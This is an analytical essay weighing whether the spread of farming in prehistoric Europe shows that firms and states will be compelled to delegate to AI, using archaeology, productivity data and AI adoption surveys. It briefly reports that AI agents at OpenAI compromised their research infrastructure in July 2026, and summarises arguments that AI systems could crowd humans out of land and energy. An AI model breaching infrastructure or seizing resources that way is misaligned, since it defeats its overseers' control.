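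Ten years earlier, Diamond had called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". The Irish Examiner's *Could AI be as transformative as the emergence of agriculture?* quotes the phrase in a warning about AI. Diamond's claim is consistent with the argument about displacement if the first adopters made the mistake and their growing numbers then took away everyone else's choice. Otherwise the two seem to conflict, since people who have no choice can hardly make a mistake.

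Diamond's argument describes the very long run well. Farmers or herders eventually occupied almost all the land in Europe that could support them, and no European people now lives mainly by foraging. The genetic evidence strengthens his claim about displacement, since so few foragers joined the farmers at the advancing frontier.

The argument that foragers were compelled to farm is weaker over the spans of time in which people make decisions. In Denmark, the Baltic and the Dnipro valley, people remained foragers for a thousand years or more while living within reach of farmers. Someone who declined to farm, lived as well as their parents had and left grandchildren who did the same was not compelled in any ordinary sense, whatever happened to the region forty generations later.

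Many foragers also found an option besides the two Diamond describes. The people of the Rhine–Meuse wetlands farmed a little but still mostly fished and hunted. The Agta forage and sell part of their catch to farmers. This trade lets them benefit from their neighbours' success, but it hasn't protected their forests or their position in Philippine society.

Taking up farming was also a less reliable way to survive than the argument implies, as the later losses of the wetland people and of Denmark's first farmers show. Some foragers may also have disappeared before any farmers arrived.

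Part of the argument is hard to test, because wherever foragers survive, one can always say that the land was unsuitable for farming or that not enough time had passed. A fair test needs a measure of suitability that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as soil, rainfall and the length of the growing season. By that standard, Denmark is a difficult case for the argument, because farmers did very well there once they arrived, unless the climate had only just changed to make that possible.

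### When local people adopt

Adoption by local foragers shows that they survived long enough to farm, but not whether they chose it freely. Their reasons could have been any of those above, and captives count as local adopters too.

The order of events is better evidence than ancestry of whether people chose to farm. People in the Rhine–Meuse wetlands still had plenty of fish and game long after they began to farm, so their adoption of farming is about as close to voluntary as any in the European evidence. The women who joined them from farming villages may have had less choice.

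When people go a long time without taking up farming, despite knowing about it, that is better evidence that they had a choice than adoption is. The foragers of Estonia and Latvia lived beside herders without taking up herding. They must have known something of what herding involved, and they could evidently live without it. If such a group later takes it up, researchers can look for what changed just beforehand. In Anatolia, some foragers seem to have taken up farming fairly early, so researchers have no such period of refusal for comparison.

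People can also refuse farming for reasons unrelated to calories. Around 1880 Smohalla, a leader of a foraging people in what is now Washington state, rejected a demand to plough. *The Concept of Fertility in the Field of Fruit Growing* quotes him as asking, "Shall I take a knife and tear my mother's bosom?" He understood what he was being offered and did not want it. But settlers were taking land across the region, so refusing to plough could not by itself preserve his people's way of life.

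## What replacement and imitation would each imply for AI

Whether foragers could decline farming is a separate question from who spread it. Foragers could decline farming, in the sense used here, if they could go on living about as well as before for several generations without farmers taking what they lived on. When farmers multiplied and moved in, some of their neighbours lost their land, but others went on fishing for centuries. Some foragers who learned to farm did so because the deer had gone, while others still had plenty to eat.

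Crossing the two questions gives four cases:

| Case | Who spread farming | Could foragers decline? | Farming example | Support for the compulsion claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Farmers, by multiplying | No | Denmark about 5,900 years ago, if competition ended foraging there | Strong |
| Growth alongside | Farmers, by multiplying | Yes | The sandy uplands of the northeastern Netherlands, about 3500 BCE | Weak |
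| Copying under pressure | Foragers, by copying | No | The Agta of San Ildefonso, who went from foraging to village labour | Strongest |
| Free copying | Foragers, by copying | Yes | Boncuklu in central Anatolia, about 8300 BCE | None |

Farmers who displaced foragers can leave the same ancestry behind as farmers whose population grew alongside them. The two kinds of copying can also leave the same ancestry as each other, so we cannot place a region in the table from DNA alone.

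A region can also move from one case to another. The archaeologist Stuart Piggott used the term "secondary Neolithic" for cultures in western Europe in which foragers seem to have taken up parts of farming after the first immigrant farmers arrived. Tsoupas and colleagues connect this idea to their finding that farmers and foragers mixed more over the centuries.

### What each case would support

When adopters displace non-adopters, the non-adopters lose regardless of what they prefer. If farmers drove the foragers out of Denmark, the Danish case strongly supports three of the four premises of the compulsion claim: farming gave an advantage, farmers grew at the foragers' expense, and the foragers lost their protection after a thousand years. The case provides no evidence about whether competitors can hold back together, because there is no sign that any farmers tried.

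Learning alone probably did not end foraging in Europe. *Spreading properties of a three-component reaction-diffusion model* (2018) models original farmers, converted farmers and foragers as three populations. All the foragers convert if the conversion rate is high enough, but foragers and farmers can coexist if it is low. In a simple version of such a model, the forager population grows at a yearly rate *r* when it is small, and a fraction *c* of foragers take up farming each year. The population then settles at 1 − *c*/*r* of its original size. If *c* is 0.001, as LaPolice and colleagues estimated, and *r* is 1%, it would stay at 90% of its original size indefinitely. Unless conversion became much more common once farmers had filled the land, something else must have ended foraging, such as crowding, disease or foragers moving away.

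Even so, the threat of displacement compels a group to adopt a practice only if adopting it would help the group survive. Denmark's first farmers had adopted farming in full, yet people from the steppe replaced most of their ancestry about a thousand years later. A small firm could likewise hand every decision to AI and still lose to a large firm with better systems. Its managers would be wrong to think they had to delegate to survive, since delegating would not have saved the firm.

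The cases where farming grew alongside foraging have a different lesson. About 3500 BCE, farmers of the Funnelbeaker culture, named for the shape of its pots, settled the sandy uplands of the northeastern Netherlands. Olalde and colleagues report that archaeologists have found no earlier settlements or burials there. People in the wetlands to the west stayed beside the water, where they kept fishing and hunting and did a little farming.

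Something similar may have happened along the Danube route. Tsoupas and colleagues suggest that competition there was limited because farmers may have settled land that foragers did not occupy, or because crops may have done poorly farther north and made the farmers weaker competitors. In their simulations, a few farmers also had to move very far, about 800 kilometres on average. Without such moves, only 0.03% of runs put people in the right places at the right dates. Farmers who jumped from one patch of good soil to another would have left the land in between for foragers.

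In a University of Geneva press release (2025), Tsoupas says that coexistence, rather than "violent confrontation or complete replacement", characterised the transition. The model is good evidence for long coexistence but much weaker evidence about violence, because it has no separate term for violence.

If AI follows this pattern, firms that delegate will mostly grow by doing work that nobody did before. Firms that keep people in charge would keep their customers, but their share of the economy would shrink. They would be marginalised, losing influence without being forced to change. This pattern supports the premise that delegation gives an advantage. It doesn't support the premise that adopters grow at others' expense, and it counts against the premise that non-adopters have no lasting shelter. But marginalisation can turn into displacement. Even the limited competition that Tsoupas and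 colleagues estimated would eventually have crowded out the foragers.

Copying under pressure would best support the compulsion claim, because the claim is about existing firms and states that change against their wishes. If a group adopts a practice only because its rivals have, and survives by doing so, then the practice gives an advantage, groups that decline it suffer, and they cannot escape the competition. Such a case also somewhat supports the premise that competitors cannot hold back together, since each group that adopts the practice adds to the pressure on the rest.

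This is the case with the least evidence from prehistoric Europe. The Agta of San Ildefonso are a recent example, but immigrants were only part of the pressure on them. They survived by joining the village economy but did not become the equals of the people who had displaced them.

People can also lack an alternative when they have no rivals. At Franchthi Cave in southern Greece, crops and herds arrived a little under 9,000 years ago. *The impact of environmental change on Palaeolithic and Mesolithic plant use* argues that the rising sea had by then destroyed so much of the coast that foragers could no longer live mainly on wild plants and game. If local people took up farming there, they had little choice because they had lost land to the sea, rather than to other farmers. A country with too few doctors might similarly let AI systems decide on treatments even if no other country did. An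 agreement among rivals to hold back would not relieve that kind of pressure.

Copying under pressure is also easy to confuse with copying out of admiration. Foragers might have planted the same wheat whether they feared a large village or admired it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that most historical cases are unclear because communities imitate those they look up to, who are often rich and powerful.

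Boncuklu looks more like free copying. Baird, Fairbairn and colleagues (2018), in *Agricultural origins on the Anatolian plateau*, conclude that foragers there took up cultivation in the middle of the ninth millennium BCE. The villagers still lived mainly on wild food, and some of their neighbours "chose to actively disregard cultivation". Feldman and colleagues found that the villagers' ancestry was mostly local.

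If most foragers had taken up farming by freely copying it, its spread would not be an example of compulsion. The claim about AI could still be true, but its supporters would need other evidence. Free copying can still leave later generations without a choice, as when a village grows too large to return to foraging. Similarly, a firm that freely chose to delegate work to AI and let its experts go might be unable to reverse the decision, even if it never had a serious competitor.

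### What "adopt or lose out" rules out

In Dafoe's version of the claim, groups under pressure from a rival with a useful technology eventually either adopt it or lose their resources. The spread of farming fits Dafoe's claim whether foragers adopted farming by imitation or lost their resources as farmers multiplied and replaced them, so the long dispute between those two explanations cannot test it.

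Dafoe's claim is consistent with both replacement and imitation, but it is still informative because it rules out two other outcomes. In one, non-adopters survive and lose nothing. In the other, a group gives up a useful practice while its neighbours keep it, and does no worse as a result.

Prehistory has candidates for both, such as the long-lasting foragers of the Dnipro valley and the farmers who took up fishing at Lepenski Vir.

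But as with Diamond's argument, a defender can explain away counterexamples by saying that the pressure had not yet arrived or that farming gave no advantage there. Because neither exception has limits, hardly anything could count against the claim.

A fair test of the claim would set a deadline and define a loss before anyone looked at the evidence. Suppose the deadline is 200 years, or about eight generations, and a loss means less land, fewer people or a worse diet because of the adopters. The foragers of Denmark would then be evidence against the claim, since they held their territory for a thousand years while farmers lived south of the Baltic. Eastern Spain may be evidence for it, since farmers outnumber foragers there within 175 years in the model by Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues. But that model includes foragers who left the area as losses, and they would fit the definition here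 only if farmers had driven them out.

The people of Pınarbaşı lived on the same plain as Boncuklu, only about 30 kilometres away, but kept foraging, so a difference in climate is unlikely to explain why they refused farming. According to *Agriculture initiated by indigenous peoples, not Fertile Crescent migration* (2018), a University of Liverpool press release, people later abandoned Pınarbaşı and its community disappeared from the archaeological record. The way of life at Boncuklu, by contrast, contributed to that of the much larger settlement at Çatalhöyük.

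There is only weak evidence that this community declined farming and lost out. *Variable kinship patterns in Neolithic Anatolia revealed by ancient genomes* gives radiocarbon dates for Boncuklu from about 8300 to 7600 BCE, so the village that adopted farming ended too. The people of Pınarbaşı may have moved to a farming village, where archaeologists would have trouble recognising them. No one knows whether farmers caused them to leave.

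Dafoe's example of Japan also shows why timing matters. Its rulers brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, and the country did largely without firearms for about 200 years. Then an American fleet arrived in 1853 with steamships and cannon. Dafoe concludes that the policy lasted only as long as the West chose not to force Japan to change it. That reasonably explains how the policy ended, but several generations had lived their whole lives under it. A forecast about civilisation may not need a date, but a company deciding whether to delegate to AI this year needs to know whether the pressure to do so will arrive in three years or in a hundred.

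The foragers' long survival should not reassure such a company much, because farmers multiplied slowly. At 2.8% a year, a population doubles about every 25 years. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues estimate that foragers lasted 341 years beside farmers in eastern Spain and 735 in Denmark, or roughly 14 to 30 doubling times. If firms that delegate could double in size every year, that many doubling times would pass in 14 to 30 years. The comparison is crude, since neither farmers nor firms can keep doubling for that long, but it suggests that protection that lasted centuries for foragers might last only decades for a firm.

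### Who plays the farmers

Writers who compare AI with farming do not always make clear who the farmers stand for. The farmers could stand for firms and states that delegate to AI, and the foragers for those that keep people in charge. Or the farmers could stand for the AI systems themselves, and the foragers for all of humanity.

Kulveit and colleagues make arguments of both kinds, though not in terms of farming. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose to those that give it up, a contest between organisations run by people. They also describe AI systems that outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and suggest that some systems may in effect own themselves.

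If the farmers in this comparison are firms that delegate work to AI, other firms can imitate them. A firm that has refused to delegate can buy an AI system next month, much more easily than a forager could learn to keep a herd through the winter. If it keeps refusing and closes, its staff and owners live on. Even if many firms closed and were replaced, the people in them would not share the fate of foragers who died childless.

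If AI systems play the role of the farmers, people cannot save themselves by imitation, because using AI does not turn a person into an AI system. There is also no counterpart to the women who married into the wetland communities and probably taught them to farm. Delegating decisions to AI might make matters worse, because each one gives the systems more control over resources. "Compulsory" is the wrong word for adoption in this reading, since people could be displaced whether or not any one of them adopts AI.

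The comparison with foragers also fails because farmers did not need foragers to feed them or let them multiply, whereas AI systems run on chips and electricity that people supply. Most of the economy still consists of people working for other people, and Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US output has stayed at about 60% for over a century. They fear that this dependence on people will end. Until it does, people have a kind of bargaining power over AI that foragers never had over farmers.

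People also own the land and the power stations, and courts enforce their ownership. An AI system, or the company running it, would have to buy these resources, whereas farmers could just clear a forest. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a market can still move land and energy away from people if AI systems use these resources more productively and can pay more. How well owners fared would then depend on what they were paid and on whether governments kept protecting their property. People who owned nothing would be much closer to the foragers' position.

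The compulsion claim is that when some firms and states delegate to AI, their rivals will have to delegate too, which makes sense only if the rivals can. The farmers in the analogy must therefore be the firms and states that delegate, rather than the AI systems. The claim that AI systems might crowd out humanity is a separate one about what could follow. Competition could lead firms to delegate, and the systems they rely on could then gain control of resources.

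Evidence for one reading can be wrongly used to support the other. The near disappearance of forager ancestry from early farming Europe is a frightening precedent if AI systems are the farmers. But it is poor evidence that competition will force a bank to let an AI system approve loans, because few of those foragers took up farming.

### Farming a little, delegating a little

Boncuklu and the Rhine–Meuse wetlands show that a community can adopt part of a new way of life without adopting the rest. For at least five centuries, the people of Boncuklu grew some wheat, lentils and peas and experimented with herding on a very small scale, but got most of their food from wild cattle, boar, fish, wetland birds, nuts and fruit. Archaeologists usually treat such mixtures as brief stages on the way to full farming. Andrew Fairbairn, who co-directed the excavation, said in the University of Liverpool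 release that the finding "does not fit existing theory".

Large studies can easily miss partial adopters. LaPolice and colleagues count anyone who mostly farms as a farmer, which is sensible in a model of a whole continent but leaves no category for people who both farm and forage. A count of firms that "use AI" similarly combines firms that ask AI for advice with firms that let it act.

The people of Boncuklu resemble a firm that lets AI handle routine orders but leaves prices, hiring and investment to people. The important similarity is that neither depends heavily on the new method. A village that got only a small part of its food from crops could survive a failed harvest, and it could stop planting if the crops weren't worth the work. Similarly, a firm that still has people who know how to make its main decisions can switch off a system that performs badly.

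Partial farming lasted as long as other foods remained sufficient. *The impact of environmental change on Palaeolithic and Mesolithic plant use* compares Boncuklu with Franchthi Cave. People at both sites took up selected crops, which remained a minor addition at Boncuklu but helped to reorganise the whole economy at Franchthi, where the wild food had largely gone. By this reasoning, firms can use AI without fully delegating to it for as long as the decisions they reserve for people are worth the cost.

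That condition may be harder to meet with AI. Improvements in farming harmed the foragers' half of the diet only when farmers took over the land or water, because better wheat did not make fish less nourishing. But AI does the same job as the person who decides, so better AI directly reduces the value of having a person decide. If AI systems improve every year, a division of work that makes sense now may not for long.

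The mixed economies did end. Baird and colleagues argue that the communities around Boncuklu became large settlements committed to farming in the later eighth millennium BCE. In the Rhine–Meuse wetlands, people began to farm more intensively around 3000 BCE, when the plough arrived. Electricity in Britain, another of Dafoe's examples, followed a similar course. Britain kept small local power systems until they cost too much, then moved to a national grid. The historian Thomas Hughes thought the local systems suited Britain's idea of democracy.

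People in Britain could have electricity without adopting the most efficient system, and most firms can likewise use AI without fully delegating work to it. Partial adoption weakens the compulsion claim for as long as it lasts. However, these cases give no reason to think it will be permanent, and the British case suggests that it can end once it becomes too expensive.

### How much one family of cases can show

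People who argue about AI often pick a favourite precedent, such as electricity, social media or nuclear weapons. *No True Scotland* calls this "reference class tennis" and argues for considering a wide range of premodern cases and assessing each individually. Dismissing every society that contradicts a theory of technology as too primitive to count would make the theory impossible to refute.

The opposite mistake is to count related cases as if they were independent. Farmers in Spain, Germany and Denmark had much the same crops and animals, descended largely from the same Anatolian population and met closely related foragers. Statisticians have a rough formula for this problem. If *n* cases have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, they carry about as much information as

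*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. Thirty European regions with a correlation of 0.5 would be worth about two. Both figures are illustrative, but the result changes little if archaeologists add another thirty regions of the same kind. Africa, Japan and the Pacific add more, because different people spread different crops there.

Survival also biases the sample. *No True Scotland* warns that we judge past societies by what lasted, so those that built in stone look more successful than those that built in wood. Forager camps leave less behind than farming villages, and foragers who lived well for centuries beside farmers may be missing from the record. Writers chose farming as a precedent for AI because it spread almost everywhere, and they seldom mention practices that gave an early advantage and then died out.

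It is less clear how the difference in period affects the comparison. The economist Robert Heilbroner, whom *No True Scotland* quotes, thought that technical change before capitalism was more accidental because no strong economic pressure guided it. If so, farming understates the pressure on a modern firm. But slow change is easier to study because the effects of one innovation have time to appear before the next arrives. Farming spread over thousands of years, which gives researchers time to see what happened to those who declined it.

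A calculation shows how much difference all this can make. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the compulsion claim is true of AI. Suppose also that, if farming is a good guide to AI, the farming evidence is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If farming is not a good guide, the evidence is equally likely either way. With a probability *q* that farming is a good guide, the evidence multiplies the odds by

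3*q* + (1 − *q*)

If *q* is 20%, the odds go from 1 to 1.4, and the probability from 50% to about 58%.

Even the factor of three is on the high side. If competition compels adoption, we would expect foraging to end almost everywhere, as it did, but we would not expect the long holdouts, the stable mixtures or the adopters who were themselves replaced. Because the evidence points both ways, the right factor could be close to one. If so, the history of farming should hardly change anyone's mind about whether AI will be compulsory.

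More recent evidence could carry more weight. *Technological Change and the International System* uses more than 90,000 observations of countries adopting twenty technologies between 1820 and 2009, and finds that adoption came in waves. Firms and states in that period already competed in markets and arms races much like today's. If such evidence also favoured the claim by three to one, and had an 80% chance of being a good guide to AI, it would raise the same 50% to about 72%.

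## Whether firms and states that decline a technology vanish or copy it

Archaeologists can rarely tell whether a band of foragers died out, moved away or joined the farmers. Economists have much better records for firms. The US Census Bureau surveys factories and shops every five years, so researchers can see which stayed open, closed or opened. They can then work out how much of an industry's progress came from businesses improving and how much from better businesses replacing worse ones. States are too few and too long-lived for such statistics, so the evidence about them comes mostly from individual histories.

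### Dividing up productivity growth

Productivity is output per unit of input, such as sales per hour worked. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, compare several ways of tracing an industry's productivity growth to its plants. All start from a weighted average:

*P* = Σ *s* · *p*

Here *p* is the productivity of each plant and *s* is its share of the industry's output or labour. In the version they explain most fully, the change in *P* between two censuses has five parts:

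- Within: each surviving plant's gain in productivity, multiplied by its old share.
- Between: each surviving plant's change in share, multiplied by how far its old productivity was above or below the old industry average.
- Cross: each surviving plant's change in share multiplied by its change in productivity. This is positive when the plants that improve also expand.
- Entry: each new plant's share, multiplied by how far its productivity exceeds the old average.
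- Exit: each closed plant's old share, multiplied by how far its productivity fell short of the old average.

Suppose plant A has half of an industry's labour and a productivity of 100, plant B has 30% and 110, and plant C has 20% and 85. The labour-weighted average is 100. Ten years later, A has improved to 110 but shrunk to 40%, B has grown to 40% without improving, C has closed, and a new plant, D, has 20% and a productivity of 120. The average is now 112. A's improvement adds 5 points, B's expansion adds 1, D's arrival adds 4 and C's closure adds 3. The cross term subtracts 1 because A shrank as it improved.

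The within part most closely matches selection by imitation, although it also includes improvements that plants developed in-house. The between, entry and exit parts correspond to selection by replacement.

### Factories improved, shops closed

In American manufacturing, output per hour rose by about 21% between 1977 and 1987, and most of the gain came from plants that survived the whole decade. *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2002) found that in retail, most of the gain came from new stores replacing ones that closed.

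| Sector | Share of growth from improvement within survivors | Share from openings and closures |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 1977–87 | 70–77% | 29–30% |
| Retail, 1987–97 | Under 20% | Nearly all |
| Department stores, 1987–97 | 56% | 59% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because they leave out the between and cross terms. The manufacturing result also depends on the measure of productivity. For multifactor productivity, which counts capital and materials as well as labour, the within share is 48% by one method and 65% by another, but openings and closures contribute about a quarter by both methods.

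Steel is an example of firms surviving by adapting. As small mills that melt scrap took business from the big integrated works, many of the older plants retooled and laid off workers. The average steelworker's plant had 7,000 employees in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. Improvement within surviving plants produced 93% of the industry's growth in output per hour.

Of the retail shops open in 1987, 70% of the least productive fifth had closed by 1997, compared with 39% of the most productive fifth. The closures among the most productive shops suggest that many shops close for reasons other than being outcompeted, such as an owner's retirement.

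Much of American retail changed in roughly the way that farming spread by migration, with successful chains opening new branches and weak independent shops closing. If the productivity of surviving shops in 1987 is set at 100, new branches of existing firms reached 111 in 1997, and shops opened by new firms reached only 93. Shops whose whole firm disappeared had been at 75. Some rivals copied the chains instead. Foster and colleagues cite a McKinsey study which found that competition from Wal-Mart pushed other retailers to adopt its technology and methods.

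These results support the premise that adopters grow at non-adopters' expense, more strongly for shops than for factories. However, they don't show that the shops that closed had declined a new technology, because the researchers had sales and staff figures from the retail census but no record of which shops had bought scanners or computerised their stock. In manufacturing, where such records exist, Foster and colleagues cite a finding that gives reason to doubt the first premise. Plants with advanced technology were more productive, but adopting it was only weakly related to how much their productivity changed, so the plants that bought new machines may already have been more productive.

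The retail result may also be specific to its decade. Retail seems to have been one of the first American sectors in which the rate of firms opening and closing later fell (Artz et al., *Churning in Rural and Urban Retail Markets*).

### Japan and the gun

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. Within a few decades, rival lords were fielding guns in large numbers. They copied the technology under pressure, since a lord who declined it risked losing his land.

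The pressure ended when one family, the Tokugawa, took control of the country in 1600. They required gunmakers to have a licence and became their main customer. After they put down a rebellion in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), written with nuclear weapons in mind, made this period famous as proof that a society can give up a superior weapon.

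Historians of Japan strongly doubt that the country chose to give up guns. The shogunate's rules of the 1630s still required lords to bring a set number of guns when it called them to war, and domains kept guns in their armouries. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes guns as ordinary tools in the countryside, where farmers used them to drive off boar and deer. Japan kept its guns but largely stopped fighting with them and improving them. Peace explains much of that change without any decision to refuse the technology.

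In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy sailed into the bay below Japan's capital, Edo, with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that the country open its ports. He came back with a larger fleet early the next year and got a treaty. Further treaties in 1858 limited Japan's tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts.

Some Japanese lords had begun to copy Western weapons before Perry came. They knew that Britain had defeated China in 1842, and the domain of Saga, in Kyushu, had built a furnace for casting iron cannon. Others learned from Western attacks. British ships bombarded Kagoshima, the capital of the Satsuma domain, in 1863, and a Western fleet attacked the Chōshū domain the following year. Both domains armed themselves with Western rifles and led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868. The new Meiji government abolished the domains in 1871, introduced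 conscription in 1873 and stopped paying the samurai their hereditary stipends in 1876. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

Japan survived by imitation, but the shogunate, more than 250 domains and the samurai as a legal class did not. Similarly, a firm might survive by adopting AI but no longer need its board of directors.

Japan's case strongly supports the claim that a state can lose its protection from outside rivals and then have to change fast. It is much weaker evidence that Japan became vulnerable because it neglected guns. China had never stopped using guns in war, and Britain defeated it anyway. Both countries lacked steamships, modern artillery and the industry to build them. Even if Japan had spent two centuries improving the matchlock, it would probably have been in much the same position when Perry arrived.

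Japan's isolation made its long pause possible. The sea kept out foreign armies, and a single government controlled nearly everyone in the country who might have built up an arsenal. A kingdom with hostile neighbours across a river could not have waited two hundred years. Few firms have anything like Japan's protection. Japan itself lost the protection of the sea when other countries developed steamships, which it lacked and which could cross on schedule and against the wind. AI could weaken some firms' protection in a similar way. A local law firm may keep some of its clients because foreign competitors don't speak the language, and a good translation system removes that advantage whether or not the firm uses one.

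Japan is one case, and most states that disappeared did so for reasons other than declining a technology. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal finds that about a third of all states since 1816 have lost their independence, but that conquest has rarely been the cause since 1945. The states most at risk were buffers between two rivals, such as Poland. Their location was dangerous whatever technology they adopted. A state that declines AI today is therefore more likely to lose influence than independence, unless AI makes conquest attractive again.

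### Who uses AI, and for what

The Census Bureau surveys American firms about their use of AI every two weeks. The share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 5.4% by February 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that the rate rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to ask about AI "in any business function", such as marketing or accounts. About 18% of firms said yes at the end of that year. Part of the jump from earlier figures must come from the new wording, so the two sets of figures cannot be read as one continuous series. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the rate was 19.8% in early May 2026. It was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and around 14% in retail. Among firms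 with fewer than 20 employees, it had not changed significantly since December.

So about four in five American firms had still not adopted AI in spring 2026. The official count may miss some use, because employees often start using AI on their own. In another survey that Allen cites, from November 2025, about 41% of people said they used generative AI for work.

AI seems to have spread mostly because firms decided to use it, much as foragers might have decided to add a crop. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that the share using it at the end of June matched those plans. Closures cannot explain much of the rise. For closures alone to raise the share of firms using AI from, say, 6% to 10% in a year, 43% of the non-adopters would have to close. New firms that used AI from the start may account for some of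 the growth, but most of it must come from existing firms copying others.

There is less evidence about whether adopters are growing by taking business from other firms. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from about 117,000 firms that responded to a longer set of questions in the winter of 2025–26. Firms that used AI more broadly reported better business. But successful firms can more easily afford to experiment, as with the manufacturing plants that bought advanced machines, and the survey doesn't show whether an adopter's new sales came from its rivals. Only about a tenth of the firms approached answered, which adds some doubt.

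Two-thirds of the firms that used AI said it only supplemented tasks their workers already did. The other third, about 6% of all firms, includes every firm that used AI to replace tasks and some that created new tasks without replacing any. Of the firms that replaced tasks, 71% replaced only a small number. Cuts in employment because of AI were rare, at 2%, though *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that they were more common among firms that used AI in more functions.

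A replaced task is only a rough measure of delegation. A firm that uses AI to type up its invoices has replaced a task without delegating any significant decision. But 45% of AI users applied it to strategy and business development, where managers could accept all of its advice and still report that AI only assists. Most American firms don't use AI at all, so they cannot yet be delegating much to it.

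### Delegation where it has gone furthest

Companies that build AI are much further along in using it. OpenAI has published figures on how its researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs over many steps. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October 2026 agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

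Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that the increase may not be purely a gain in ability, because researchers may have changed what they assigned. But a change in what people are willing to assign is as interesting for the question of delegation as a change in what the agents can do.

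The researchers evidently think the advantage is large. In a survey that posed a hypothetical choice, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents. This is an opinion, not a measured gain, but it comes from people who use the agents every day and is the best evidence so far that delegation gives an advantage.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, reported that people still set research priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided when to release a system. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The most enthusiastic adopters then resembled the people of the Rhine–Meuse wetlands, who farmed but did not depend on farming alone, although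 OpenAI's division of work between people and agents was changing from month to month.

OpenAI also reversed some decisions. In July 2026 it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service they trained on until it could restore the service with tighter restrictions. It paused part of its training for two weeks. A village that had cleared its forest for farming could not have returned to hunting as quickly.

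Individuals also hand over decisions, often when they face no competition. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. Some users asked Claude to write romantic messages, apparently sent them unchanged, and came back for more. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

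Severe potential for even the most common type of such harm appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who left ratings may also have changed. Users rated these moderate or severe cases higher than average, and competition did not force anyone to use AI for personal tasks such as writing love letters.

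Sharma and colleagues also suggest how private habits might interact with competition. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win while their human members mostly go along with the AI, work may drift away from what anybody values, even though a person is nominally in charge throughout.

### Slow institutions

The best-known argument that none of this will happen quickly comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing a method from building products on it, and both from the much slower work of changing how organisations operate. Factory owners got little benefit from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and workflows, which took about forty years. Hospitals, banks and courts have rules and liabilities that slow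 them further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people spending more of their working time specifying and overseeing what AI does.

They also doubt that competition rewards firms for giving up control. A system that makes expensive mistakes is a bad product, and regulators and courts can add to the expense. Self-driving cars give this some support. Uber sold its programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after a serious accident in 2023, while the more cautious Waymo expanded.

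The argument has held up well for ordinary firms. Three years after the Census Bureau began asking about AI use, most firms still don't use AI, and most of those using it keep people on the job, even though the systems have improved so much. Weak technology is no longer a good explanation for the delay, so the remaining explanation is organisations and their habits.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the companies that build AI less well. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that software research is the easiest place to adopt AI, because it has few outside rules and its mistakes are often easy to undo. But the July incident shows that a leading company will also deploy agents it can't fully control and add the controls later.

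More importantly for the compulsion claim, slow institutions protect non-adopters only if they also slow competitors. A licensing rule does this, because a new hospital needs a licence as much as an old one. Habit slows only existing firms. If an established insurer takes fifteen years to reorganise around AI, a new insurer can be built around it from the start. Some of the theories that Foster and colleagues review assume that only new plants can use a new technology, so progress comes entirely through openings and closures. American retail in the 1990s came close to that. The harder it is for existing firms to change, the more likely AI is to spread by replacement.

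### How fast each process would work

Under the share equation, the number of years adopters take to go from 1% to 99% of a market is about 9.2 divided by their yearly growth advantage. The same calculation works for copying, so the survey figures can be compared with two assumed growth advantages. The faster copying rate below matches a rise from 6% to 10% of firms in a year, and the slower one matches the rise from 18% to 19.8% in the first four months of 2026.

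| Process | Yearly rate | Years from 1% to 99% | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, modest advantage | 10% | 92 | 28 |
| Growth, extreme advantage | 50% | 18 | 6 |
| Copying, pace of early 2026 | 34% | 27 | 8 |
| Copying, pace of 2024–25 | 55% | 17 | 5 |

A growth advantage of 10% a year is modest only in relative terms. After a decade, adopters would be 2.7 times as large relative to non-adopters. With an advantage of 50%, they would be almost 150 times as large, and it is hard to imagine thousands of ordinary firms sustaining that.

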